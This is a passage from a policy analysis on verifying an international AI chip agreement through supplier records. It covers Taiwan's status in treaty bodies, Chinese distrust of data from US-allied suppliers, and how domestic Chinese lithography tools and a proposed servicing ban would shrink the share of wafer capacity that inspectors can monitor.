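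In 1998, Taiwan also accepted the stronger inspection measures of the Additional Protocol through an exchange of letters with the IAEA. This may be the most useful precedent for chips, because Taiwan took on new duties without joining the agency, even though China had been a member for 14 years.

### Who stopped the plutonium work?

The inspections mattered because Taiwan had a secret nuclear weapons programme. In January 1977, an American team and an IAEA inspector found suspicious activities at its nuclear research institute. According to Carnegie Endowment (2007), Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to hide an exit port in the research reactor's fuel pond, through which they could have removed spent fuel to extract plutonium. They had also been in touch with a Dutch firm about the extraction technology.

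Taipei accepted American demands to redirect the research that April, but by autumn 1978 a US team had seen signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. The IAEA played a vital role in uncovering Taiwan's nuclear activities of the 1970s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997).

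In the 1980s, Taiwan began building a secret plant to separate plutonium. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Washington learned of the project from an informant, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi. Under American pressure, Taiwan stopped construction in 1988 and shut down the research reactor. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program* describes 50 trucks filling the plant with concrete.

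The IAEA had a legal channel into Taiwan, but the United States had the informant and the leverage. Taiwan relied on the United States for reactor fuel and military support, so it could hardly refuse American demands. In the nuclear case, Washington wanted to know what Taiwan was hiding. An AI inspectorate could count on the same leverage only when Washington wanted the facts disclosed. TSMC's largest AI customers are American, so an accurate count of their wafers could expose an American violation, and Washington might then press Taiwan to withhold the records.

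### Trade and fishing

The chemical weapons treaty makes no special arrangement for Taiwan. Its inspectors do not go there, and since 2000 the treaty has banned members from trading certain chemicals with non-members. For some chemicals in wider use, a member must get an end-use certificate before exporting to a non-member. The treaty therefore restricts the trade of Taiwan's chemical companies even though their government cannot join it. A similar ban in an AI treaty would cut members off from their main source of AI processors, so the drafters would have to make an exception for Taiwan.

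The World Trade Organization (WTO) is open to any customs territory that runs its own trade policy, whether or not it is a state. Taiwan joined in January 2002, three weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". It has a vote, can bring disputes against other members and files the same kinds of trade notifications as they do.

Fisheries bodies go further in adapting their rules to Taiwan. Taiwan has one of the world's largest long-distance fishing fleets, so limits on catching Pacific tuna would achieve little without its participation. The treaty that established the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission therefore allows a "fishing entity" to accept the same duties as the member states through a separate document. Taiwan takes part on these terms, under the name Chinese Taipei, alongside China and the United States. It reports its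 catches, and its boats carry satellite transmitters.

An AI treaty could include a similar clause for a "chip-producing entity", and the practical case for one would be even stronger. But advanced chips matter far more than tuna to China's security and to its claim on Taiwan, so Beijing would probably scrutinize the clause's wording.

### What Taipei's own files contain

Taiwan's government has records that TSMC does not, because much of the island's chip trade involves other companies. Customs declarations list the exporter, the goods, their value and the first destination. They cover TSMC, the packaging firm ASE and server builders such as Foxconn and Quanta. But one tariff code covers processors of all kinds, so inspectors would need part numbers from the invoices to identify accelerators.

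The economics ministry also keeps export licence files for what Taiwan calls strategic high-tech commodities. In June 2025, it added 601 organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, to the list of those that Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply with such goods. An application to supply one of them would be an obvious record for inspectors to examine. Sophgo's orders would not have stood out in the same way, because nobody had yet linked the company to Huawei.

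A trade pact of February 2026 between the American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy, and its Taiwanese counterpart would widen these controls. Under Article 5.2, Taiwan would align its export rules with American ones, particularly for semiconductors. It would also take new measures against the diversion of advanced chips to China and a few other countries, and extend its controls to intangible technology. That extension suggests that the present files have gaps where companies send chip designs abroad electronically. Taiwan's legislature had to review the pact before it could take effect, according to ABS News Service's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026).

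### Four channels for chip data

An inspectorate could get chip data without making Taiwan a member. The table lists four ways to do this and the objection each government would most likely raise to each one.

| Channel | Beijing | Taipei | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors rely on TSMC's plants abroad | Most American AI chips would escape the count | It would add to the pressure to move production overseas | Its own plants would face closer checks than Taiwan's |
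| TSMC reports as a company | Taiwanese officials would still have to approve the reports | A private firm would be handling a matter of national security | The files would reveal American designers' orders |
| Another state passes on the data | An American go-between could edit them | Another government would be speaking for Taiwan | A go-between other than the US would weaken its control |
| Taiwan signs a special agreement | It would look like a treaty with a state | Taiwan would have duties but no vote | It might have to answer for Taiwan's compliance |

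Relying on plants abroad raises the fewest legal questions, because inspectors would work under the host country's membership. TSMC has plants in Arizona and Japan, is building one in Germany, and makes 16-nanometre chips in Nanjing, China. But in April 2025 it expected Arizona to eventually have only about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and finer chips. That share could grow, because Taiwanese firms are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States under a January 2026 deal described in Thompson Hine's *United States and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade & Investment* (2026).

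Until it does, a customer with something to hide could order from a plant in Taiwan. Plants abroad would still be useful for checking yields. If TSMC made the same design in Arizona and Taiwan, inspectors could compare the two yields and ask about a large difference.

TSMC could report as a company by signing a contract with the inspectorate, which would avoid the question of Taiwan's legal status. But the contract would not bind Taiwan's government. Inspectors who wanted to count rejected dies in Taiwan would need visas and legal immunity, which only the government can give. INFCIRC/158 solves this problem for IAEA inspectors by requiring Taipei to grant them the agency's usual privileges. The inspectorate would also need contracts with packaging firms and server builders, and any of them might refuse to sign.

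If another state passed on the data, the United States would be the obvious choice, because foundries already send it quarterly reports. But the United States could leave out anything that embarrassed it. TSMC could guard against this by sending a cryptographic digest of each report directly to the inspectorate, which would notice if the United States had changed or withheld a report.

Beijing might offer to pass Taiwan's data to the body. A 2005 memorandum with the World Health Organization gave Beijing a say over that organization's technical contacts with Taiwan. Taipei would almost certainly refuse to send TSMC's order books through Beijing.

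Urgent tips are especially hard to send from outside an organisation. On 31 December 2019, Taiwan's disease-control agency emailed the World Health Organization (WHO) about unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Taiwan later argued that the email had hinted that the disease spread between people, and complained that member states never saw its information. The WHO replied that the email contained no such warning. Taiwan had no seat from which to raise the matter again. An AI treaty could avoid a similar dispute by requiring the inspectorate to log and acknowledge every tip, whoever sends it.

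Some information about Taiwan's chip industry can come from outside Taiwan. ASML knows which machines it has installed there, and South Korean memory makers know how many stacks they have sent there for packaging. Inspectors could check Taiwan's figures against these records, but they would not identify the customers from them.

A special agreement would give the most complete access, because it could cover companies, customs files and inspections together. It could use the language of the 2026 trade pact, which avoids calling Taiwan a state by referring to "the authorities of the territory represented by" each office. Agreements between the two offices have full force in US law, according to a government notice published by Justia (2014). The inspectorate could sign alongside them, as the IAEA did with the two governments in 1971, and add later measures through exchanges of letters.

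The timing would be much less favourable for Taiwan than in 1971, when Taipei signed before the IAEA excluded it and while China was still outside the agency. China would be in an AI inspectorate from the beginning and, under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would have a seat on the Executive Council.

China would have a reason to allow some arrangement, though. If it insisted on keeping Taiwan out completely, it would lose the best available check on how many AI chips American companies are buying. China has put practical interests first in the past. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's summary of Taiwan's nuclear history, China and the United States shared some information about the island's nuclear activities. But both governments wanted to stop Taiwan from building a bomb, whereas under an AI agreement Beijing would also have to accept Taiwanese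 records of China's own purchases.

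## Would China trust data from allies of the United States?

Beijing would have reasons to doubt Dutch, Japanese and South Korean records too, even though it recognises those countries as states. A Chinese sceptic could regard a report from any of them as an American report, because their governments apply export controls that Washington asked for, their intelligence services work with American ones, and their chip firms have to obey US law.

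The premises are largely true, but they support some Chinese fears better than others. The fears are that a supplier will report something false about China, that Washington will use accurate reports to choose its next target for export controls, and that an intelligence service will use a supplier's access to a plant to damage the plant. Most of the available evidence concerns the misuse of access or of accurate information, not false records.

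### Pax Silica and American law

On 24 June 2026, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that want their AI and chip supply chains to depend less on China. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, the US State Department founded the group in December 2025 with seven signatories, including Japan and South Korea. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Germany and the European Union among the later members. The group therefore includes the home countries of ASML, Zeiss, Tokyo Electron, Samsung and SK Hynix. As of June, Taiwan had been invited but had not signed.

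Membership in Pax Silica doesn't oblige the Netherlands to hand over anything. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) explains that the group rests on a non-binding declaration. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, signed the declaration and lobbied against the MATCH Act on the same trip. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) presents membership as a matter of economic security and jobs and never mentions China. But members can also use the group to coordinate export controls, and data about Chinese factories would help them do so.

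Chinese commentators often blame Washington for Dutch chip policy. *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites experts who attribute recent rifts over semiconductors to "US influence". Another Global Times article, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), is more relevant to supplier data. It quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, who accuses Washington of "demanding that other countries, even its own allies, provide information".

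Chinese officials object to American law on similar grounds. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the state-run People's Daily Online, reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American chip rule of November 2026 "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Long-arm jurisdiction here means the United States applying its own law to business elsewhere. In 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce opened an investigation into whether American chip measures discriminate against China.

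US law gives American officials early access to some of the records an inspectorate would want, such as the quarterly reports that foundries already file. Changing those records would be much harder, because the officials would have to persuade a foreign company to falsify its books, and its customers would have copies of many of the originals.

### A Dutch agent in Iran

A 2007 sabotage operation gives China a better reason to worry about suppliers' access to its plants. Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) summarises an investigation by the newspaper de Volkskrant, which found that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited Erik van Sabben, an engineer who did business in Iran and had family there through his wife. Van Sabben reportedly played "a crucial role" in releasing the Stuxnet virus into the control system of an underground nuclear plant,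 as part of an American and Israeli operation. The virus made valves close at the wrong moment, so gas built up and wrecked an estimated thousand centrifuges.

It is unclear how much the AIVD knew. Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* quotes Wouter Scherpenisse, a doctoral researcher in cybersecurity, who cautions that nobody can say for certain that the service took an active part. Van Sabben may not have known what he was planting.

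According to de Volkskrant, nobody told the Dutch cabinet of the time that a Dutch citizen had spread the virus. This would make a Dutch promise less reassuring to China. A minister could say in good faith that ASML's engineers only repair machines, not knowing that an intelligence service had recruited one of them.

Inspections could also serve as cover for spying. In January 1999, American officials told the New York Times that US spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's inspection teams in Iraq. But neither case involved a supplier that falsified its records. Both give a Chinese fab good reason to watch its visitors and limit remote connections, but only weak reason to disbelieve a supplier's list of machines.

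### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator was concerned about "backdoor safety risks", according to Fortune (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way around a product's security controls. The regulator asked Nvidia for explanations and proof, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

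The notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, asserts that Nvidia's chips have serious security problems. It cites calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to include tracking features, and a supposed revelation by American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. These are claims about what the United States might want or be able to do, not test results from an H20. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors.

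State-linked media then took up the accusation. Reuters' *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reports that one outlet, Yuyuan Tantian, said Nvidia could build a "remote shutdown" function into its hardware. Reuters also cites a critical commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, disputes widespread reports that the newspaper asked in a commentary how it could trust Nvidia. Outsiders can therefore easily overestimate how firmly the Party's leaders have committed to a complaint.

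The suspicion still cost Nvidia business. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work. Huawei sells competing chips, so industrial policy may have motivated the notices as much as fear of American surveillance did. If so, better evidence from Nvidia would not have changed Beijing's position.

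Chinese concern about tracking looks more reasonable now that Nvidia is requiring foreign cloud firms to run its location software. The software isn't a secret backdoor, since customers knowingly install it, but it shows that Nvidia can do some of what the regulator feared. China would probably object less if an inspectorate asked for sales and service records than if it asked for a signal from inside a Chinese data centre.

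### Disagreements between Washington and The Hague

The Dutch government has been openly resisting Washington. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Foreign Minister in Beijing* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen used a visit to China in November to reject American control of Dutch export policy. If the MATCH Act passes, the Netherlands will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report that Ma cites. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Chinese state media report all this approvingly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Dutch simply do what Washington tells them.

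ASML used its own records to contradict an American accusation that there was an EUV machine in China. That is better evidence of independence from the United States than a dispute over selling machines, which doesn't prove that the Netherlands would keep secrets from the United States. ASML also has a commercial motive to overlook violations by its Chinese customers, but this should be a bigger worry for the United States than for China.

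The Netherlands and China already have channels for discussing such records. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026), issued during Berendsen's visit, they reaffirmed their regular consultations on export controls, agreed to hold consultations on arms control and welcomed further exchanges on AI safety. The declaration doesn't mention verification, but officials could use the export-control talks for a small trial of double notification, covering the lithography machines shipped to China in one quarter. Neither government would need an inspectorate for the trial.

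China's relations with the Netherlands have also begun to recover from the Nexperia dispute. In December 2025, China's commerce ministry was still condemning the Dutch intervention (Zhong, *China urges Netherlands to restore stability in global chip supply chains*, state-run China Daily, 2025). By July 2026, the two governments had agreed to help companies settle such disputes through consultation (Xinhua, *China, Netherlands agree to help firms resolve Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

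### What China could check for itself

Every ASML machine in China has a Chinese buyer and should have an import declaration. If ASML reported twelve machines at a plant that had ten, Chinese officials could find the error by checking their own records. They might still not convince anyone else, because a government hiding two machines would also say there were ten. China's records would protect it only if other countries could tell that they hadn't been fabricated for the dispute.

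China has no copies of American orders, so if TSMC understated the number of wafers it had made for Nvidia, Chinese officials would have no invoices of their own to check the figure against. They could compare it with South Korean memory shipments, but a sceptic would object that South Korea is also in Pax Silica.

Suppliers also have a financial reason to be accurate, since a company that invented evidence against its Chinese customers could lose them. Servicing and upgrading machines earned ASML €3.3 billion worldwide in the third quarter, more than a quarter of its sales, and this work depends on customers letting its engineers in.

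The risk of losing Chinese sales is a weaker incentive for suppliers to be honest than it appears. Nvidia lost H20 orders over an accusation that nobody had publicly proved, so a supplier can't count on honesty to protect its sales. The risk would also matter little to ASML if the MATCH Act had already closed much of the Chinese market to it.

### Whose secrets would the records reveal?

Each power would learn different things about the other from supplier records.

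| Records | What Washington could learn about China | What Beijing could learn about the United States |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's immersion machines | Which Chinese plants could make advanced chips | Little, since EUV plants make most American AI chips |
| ASML's EUV machines | Whether any had reached China | The capacity of the plants that American chip designers use |
| TSMC's wafers | What Chinese designers ordered in the past | How many AI chips American companies ordered |
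| South Korean memory | How much memory Chinese firms bought | Whether the declared number of American accelerators is plausible |

Judging by its sales, most of ASML's records concern plants outside China, and the company says none of its EUV machines are in China. But American officials have other ways to learn about plants in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so they would gain the most from ASML's records on immersion machines in China, where plants are much less open to them.

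TSMC's records would mostly reveal American business. Epoch AI attributes less than 6 per cent of the world's AI chips to China. The records would also include some large entries related to China, such as Sophgo's dies and, according to a Reuters report cited by 王, the 300,000 H20 chips that Nvidia ordered in July 2025.

China could gain a lot from an exchange of data. The US government can question Nvidia directly, but China has to rely on its own intelligence and on public estimates such as Epoch AI's. A count of TSMC's wafers would give China a much better idea of how fast American companies were adding computing power.

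The treaty could require ASML and TSMC to release their data on the same day, so that neither the United States nor China had to expose itself first. If Washington blocked TSMC's figures, Beijing could keep ASML's engineers out of Chinese plants. ASML would still have its old records in the Netherlands, but they would soon go out of date.

### How useful is a biased source?

Suppose China is right that a supplier favours the United States. The supplier's reports could still be useful, depending on which country's sites it accuses. Imagine that each country has 1,000 suspected sites, 100 of which are breaking the agreement. The supplier reports 90 of the 100 guilty Chinese sites and wrongly accuses 180 of the other 900. It is much more reluctant to accuse American sites, so it reports only 30 of the 100 guilty ones and wrongly accuses nine of the other 900.

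| What the supplier reports | Chance that the site is breaking the agreement |
|---|---|
| A violation in China | 33% (90 of 270) |
| No violation in China | 1% (10 of 730) |
| A violation in the United States | 77% (30 of 39) |
| No violation in the United States | 7% (70 of 961) |

Before any report, the chance of a violation is 10 per cent at every site. An accusation against an American site would be convincing because the supplier rarely makes one. A report clearing a Chinese site would be good evidence for a similar reason, and China could use it to defend itself.

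But China would mainly want assurance that American companies were keeping the agreement, and a biased supplier could provide very little of that. A favourable report from the supplier would lower China's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 10 to 7 per cent. To learn more, China would need someone it trusted to examine the underlying records.

### What might make the data acceptable

China wants to help write the rules for AI. In October 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on China and the United States to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang did not discuss supplier data, but some terms that address China's complaints might make that data easier for China to accept.

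Equal access to the data would be the most obvious safeguard. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already requires the inspectorate to give both powers everything it receives. Washington could still use its own laws to get data from suppliers, so to keep access equal, suppliers would have to send the inspectorate whatever they sent the US government about the same chips. The treaty could also forbid governments to use the data for export controls. This ban would be hard to enforce, because American officials could say they had learned of a Chinese plant some other way. But it would at least give China grounds to complain if Washington sanctioned a plant a month after the plant's machines first appeared in a report.

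Suppliers and customers could also commit to their records before anyone had a reason to change them. After each repair, ASML's engineer and the fab could sign the same visit report, and each could send the inspectorate a cryptographic hash of it. If the hashes differed, inspectors would learn of the disagreement that day. For machines already in place, ASML and the fabs would first have to agree on an initial list. Two signatures would not prove a record complete, since ASML and a customer could agree to leave a machine out.

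A joint audit has settled an American accusation against China before. In 1993, the United States claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi and Chinese officials searched the ship at the Saudi port of Dammam with American experts present, and found none of the chemicals. The United States declined to apologise, and the episode still gives Chinese officials a reason to distrust American tips. But the search resolved the accusation because all sides saw the same containers opened.

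Finding neutral auditors for a chip plant would be harder. If China objects to auditors from Pax Silica members, that rules out many people with the right experience, since the group includes Japan, South Korea, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and India. Malaysia, which packages and tests a lot of chips, was not on The National's list of members in June. Each power could instead appoint some of the auditors, who would have to publish any disagreement. This might work at a plant in South Korea, but Taipei would be very unlikely to let an auditor from Beijing read TSMC's order books. An auditor from a third country, approved by both Beijing and Taipei, would have a better chance.

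China would also want a right of reply. Inspectors could show an accused government the records and give it two weeks to answer before they announced a finding, then publish its answer with the finding. They should first secure the relevant files and, if possible, the site, so that the government can't use the two weeks to hide evidence. If they clear a country, they should announce that as prominently as they announced the suspicion.

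A right of reply would help only if China was willing to use it. When a journalist asked about Taiwan's detention of two Super Micro employees in a chip-smuggling investigation, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered that this was "not a question about foreign affairs". If China also refused to discuss Taiwanese evidence with an inspectorate, the right of reply would not help establish whether the evidence was right.

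### Would Washington trust Chinese suppliers?

China could reasonably expect reports from other countries' firms only if its own firms reported too, and an inspectorate would need the Chinese reports anyway. SMIC would have to declare its wafers, Chinese memory makers their shipments, and Chinese toolmakers the location of each machine.

Many American politicians would doubt these figures. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* traces the bill partly to a congressional report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips. Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, said China was "actively working to break the law and smuggle American chips", according to Capitol Releases. These complaints are about smuggling and the use of American chips, so they don't show that SMIC or a Chinese toolmaker falsifies its records.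 The American charges against people connected with Super Micro suggest that smuggling isn't only a Chinese problem.

A sounder reason to doubt Chinese suppliers is that when a Chinese toolmaker sells a machine to SMIC, China controls both the seller's and the buyer's records. When ASML makes the sale, one set of records is in the Netherlands and the other is in China, so neither government can alter both. Beijing could make the same objection to an American toolmaker's sale to an Intel plant in Arizona, because the United States would control both sets. For sales within either country, matching records would prove little, and inspectors would have to go into the plants and count the machines.

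## Will Western lithography records still matter as China builds its own tools?

ASML sold almost 99 per cent of the world's immersion DUV machines in 2024, according to market data in AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Its sales records therefore list nearly every plant that could make advanced chips without EUV. But in 2026 China began small-scale production of its own immersion machines, which don't appear in those records. How quickly the records lose value depends on how well the Chinese machines work and on whether the United States stops ASML from servicing the machines it has sold.

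### Chinese lithography in late 2026

News reports often don't distinguish between prototype lithography machines, machines in trials and machines in volume production. A prototype only has to work in a laboratory. A trial machine operates inside a chip plant while engineers fix its faults. A production machine has to print good wafers every day at a tolerable cost.

| Machine | Stage in late 2026 | Use for AI chips |
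|---|---|---|
| Dry machines from Shanghai Micro Electronics (SMEE) | Volume production, according to SMEE | Coarser layers only |
| Immersion DUV from Yuliangsheng and Aishengna | Trials at chip plants, with production of a few machines a year | Possible later, with multi-patterning |
| SMEE's own immersion machine, the SSA800 | Disputed, probably in trial | Unproven |
| EUV machine in Shenzhen | Prototype that produces light but no chips | None yet |

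SMEE's dry machines use longer wavelengths of light and no water. SMEE claims that more than 90 per cent of the machines' key components are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). It also says the machines have processed over ten million wafers in total, according to Shanghai Securities News (2026). About four of ASML's immersion machines could make that many wafer passes in a year.

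The immersion machines matter more. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), a Reuters story, identifies the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a startup linked to Huawei. The plan was to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng would make 12 by the end of 2026. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, so the two reports may count some of the same machines.

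SMIC and Huawei are testing Yuliangsheng's machine on simpler chips than AI processors. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) describes Aishengna's first deliveries as validation machines and notes that nobody has published figures for their speed or accuracy. ASML installs about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. Several outlets were therefore generous in using the phrase "mass production". Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026) more cautiously describes a move towards limited commercial deployment.

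Asia Times found that some Chinese media claimed SMEE had sold about ten of its SSA800 lithography machines, while others said the machine was still in testing.

The Chinese EUV prototype that Reuters described in December 2025 had not exposed a wafer by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. In October, the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). The same month, a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source, while ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, says the startup's system is three to five years from mass production.

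### Rival forecasts

AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, expects Chinese immersion machines capable of 7-nanometre production to reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s, and EUV machines in the late 2030s. It assumes that China will need roughly as long as ASML did. For example, it compares Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a machine suited to 7-nanometre chips eight years later, and TSMC began making such chips commercially three years after that. On the same schedule, China would ship such a machine in 2033 and begin commercial production with it in 2036.

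One company's history is a weak basis for a forecast. China already knows which technical approaches worked, can take apart ASML's older machines, and has far more state money behind the effort. AI may also speed up the software and simulation work. But China's suppliers of lenses and light sources have much less experience than ASML's suppliers had, and its chip plants have been reluctant to give production time to inferior machines. AI Futures Project discusses all of these factors but does not use them to calculate a revised date.

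Other forecasters expect faster progress, at least on DUV. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports the view of the Swiss bank UBS. Zhang quotes Xiang Ligang, head of a Chinese technology industry alliance, and AI Futures Project cites Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis.

| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 7-nanometre production at scale in the mid-2030s | Late 2030s | No obvious commercial stake |
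| UBS | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within a decade | Has clients who invest in chip companies |
| Dylan Patel | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 | Sells research on the industry |
| Xiang Ligang | Increasingly competitive between 2028 and 2030 | No date | Represents Chinese technology firms |

ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. The company could benefit from either a high or a low estimate, because a long lead reassures its shareholders and a short one helps it argue against export bans.

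The two forecasts disagree less than they appear to, and could both be right. UBS forecasts when China can build immersion machines in quantity, while AI Futures Project forecasts when those machines will be good enough to make 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale.

An inspectorate should worry about an earlier date than either. A commercial plant needs machines fast and reliable enough to make a profit, but a government that wanted secret accelerators could accept slow machines and throw away most of the dies.

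### How coverage falls

Coverage here means the share of a country's advanced wafer capacity that runs on machines a foreign supplier still services:

coverage = capacity on serviced foreign machines ÷ total advanced capacity

Suppose that 50 of the roughly 350 immersion machines in China work on advanced chips, that ASML services all 50, and that their number stays fixed. Each can finish 40,000 wafers a year, a mid-range figure from the earlier calculation of machine time. A Chinese-made machine finishes half as many. If a wafer holds 80 large dies, one in five works, each accelerator needs two working dies, and 95 per cent of accelerators survive packaging, a wafer yields 7.6 accelerators.

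| Chinese machines on advanced chips | Coverage | Wafers a year outside ASML's records | Accelerators those wafers could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 20,000 | 152,000 |
| 5 | 95% | 100,000 | 760,000 |
| 25 | 80% | 500,000 | 3.8 million |
| 100 | 50% | 2 million | 15.2 million |

China would have 25 machines by the end of 2027 if Aishengna met its targets, but coverage would be too low to rule out a large secret programme well before then. Secretly making 100,000 accelerators would take about 13,200 wafers, which one Chinese machine could process in eight months, and coverage would still be 99 per cent. Making a million would take seven machines, and coverage would still be above 93 per cent. Inspectors should therefore pay more attention to the number of wafers outside the records than to the percentage covered.

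These upper limits assume that the machines work properly, and the first Chinese ones do not yet. If five of them ran at a tenth of the assumed rate, they could make 76,000 accelerators a year. Other supplies, such as memory, could also limit production before lithography does. At eight memory stacks per package, 760,000 finished accelerators would need about 6.4 million stacks.

For now, ASML may also learn about Chinese-made machines. The Information, which first reported the production plan, said the first machines would go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. All three use foreign equipment, so visiting ASML engineers would probably see the Chinese machines. To keep a machine secret, a chipmaker would have to put it in a separate building or on a line with no ASML machines.

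### What a servicing ban would do

The MATCH Act, still a bill in early December, would stop ASML from servicing most of its immersion machines in China. Fedasiuk and Torres argue in their American Enterprise Institute report that without such a ban, the existing machines could keep running indefinitely and undermine every other restriction. Zhang Guobin, who runs the Chinese electronics site Eetrend, told Asia Times that machines without the original maker's maintenance face a "chronic death", though he expects China's industry to become more independent in the long run.

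ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines, Zhang Weilan reports in the Global Times. Fouquet makes a similar argument about export controls in general. According to 王, Fouquet said that a country that can't get a technology at all stops relying on the supplier and works harder on its own version.

ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, but AI Futures Project independently supports part of it. Toolmakers improve their machines by running them in working plants, and Chinese plants have avoided domestic lithography because ASML's machines are faster and waste fewer wafers. A ban would weaken that preference. But Tom's Hardware reports that since the end of 2025, China has already required new chip capacity to use at least 50 per cent domestic equipment. That policy came before the ban, so the ban's extra effect might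 be modest.

An inspectorate would lose information immediately, whatever happened to production. The next table shows the example with 25 Chinese machines if a ban covered all 50 ASML machines.

| | ASML keeps servicing | Ban cuts ASML machines' output by 30% | Ban cuts it by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers from ASML machines | 2 million | 1.4 million | 0.8 million |
| Wafers from Chinese machines | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
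| Total | 2.5 million | 1.9 million | 1.3 million |
| Coverage | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Wafers on machines no foreign supplier services | 0.5 million | 1.9 million | 1.3 million |

With a 30 per cent cut, China would make fewer chips, but almost four times as many wafers would come from machines that no foreign engineer visits. If the ban also led Chinese toolmakers to deliver 20 extra machines, these would replace two-thirds of the lost output. The ban would increase unmonitored capacity unless every ASML machine stopped, and ASML would no longer have the service data to tell whether they had.

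Assuming that coverage would fall to zero overstates the damage in the first year, because ASML would still know where it had last seen each machine. That information would go out of date as owners moved machines or stripped some for parts to keep others running.

The ban would make it harder to verify a declared number of chips, but parties to an AI agreement who mainly wanted China to have fewer chips might accept less information in return for lower output. Exempting visits that only confirm a machine's location would be of limited help. Plants let ASML's engineers in to make repairs, and would have little reason to admit one who came only to look unless a treaty required it.

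### Which records last longer?

Lithography is still the part of chipmaking where China depends most on foreign suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese suppliers accounted for 18 per cent of equipment purchases in lithography in 2025 and 25 per cent in measurement tools, but more than 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition. A plant that used a Chinese lithography machine would probably still need foreign measurement tools, so the makers of those tools might know of a plant that ASML had never visited. The Chinese memory maker YMTC is moving towards plants with mostly domestic equipment, so information from foreign measurement-tool makers will become less useful too.

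Parts suppliers could help inspectors count China's own machines. Many critical components still come from Japan, and according to Tom's Hardware, late deliveries held 2026 production to about five machines. If each machine needs one imported light source, the number delivered roughly limits how many machines China can build, apart from those using stockpiled or second-hand parts. That limit would disappear once a Chinese supplier such as RSLaser, which Huawei's investment arm backs, could make a good enough replacement. A wider export ban would remove it sooner, since Japanese firms would have no lawful deliveries to report.

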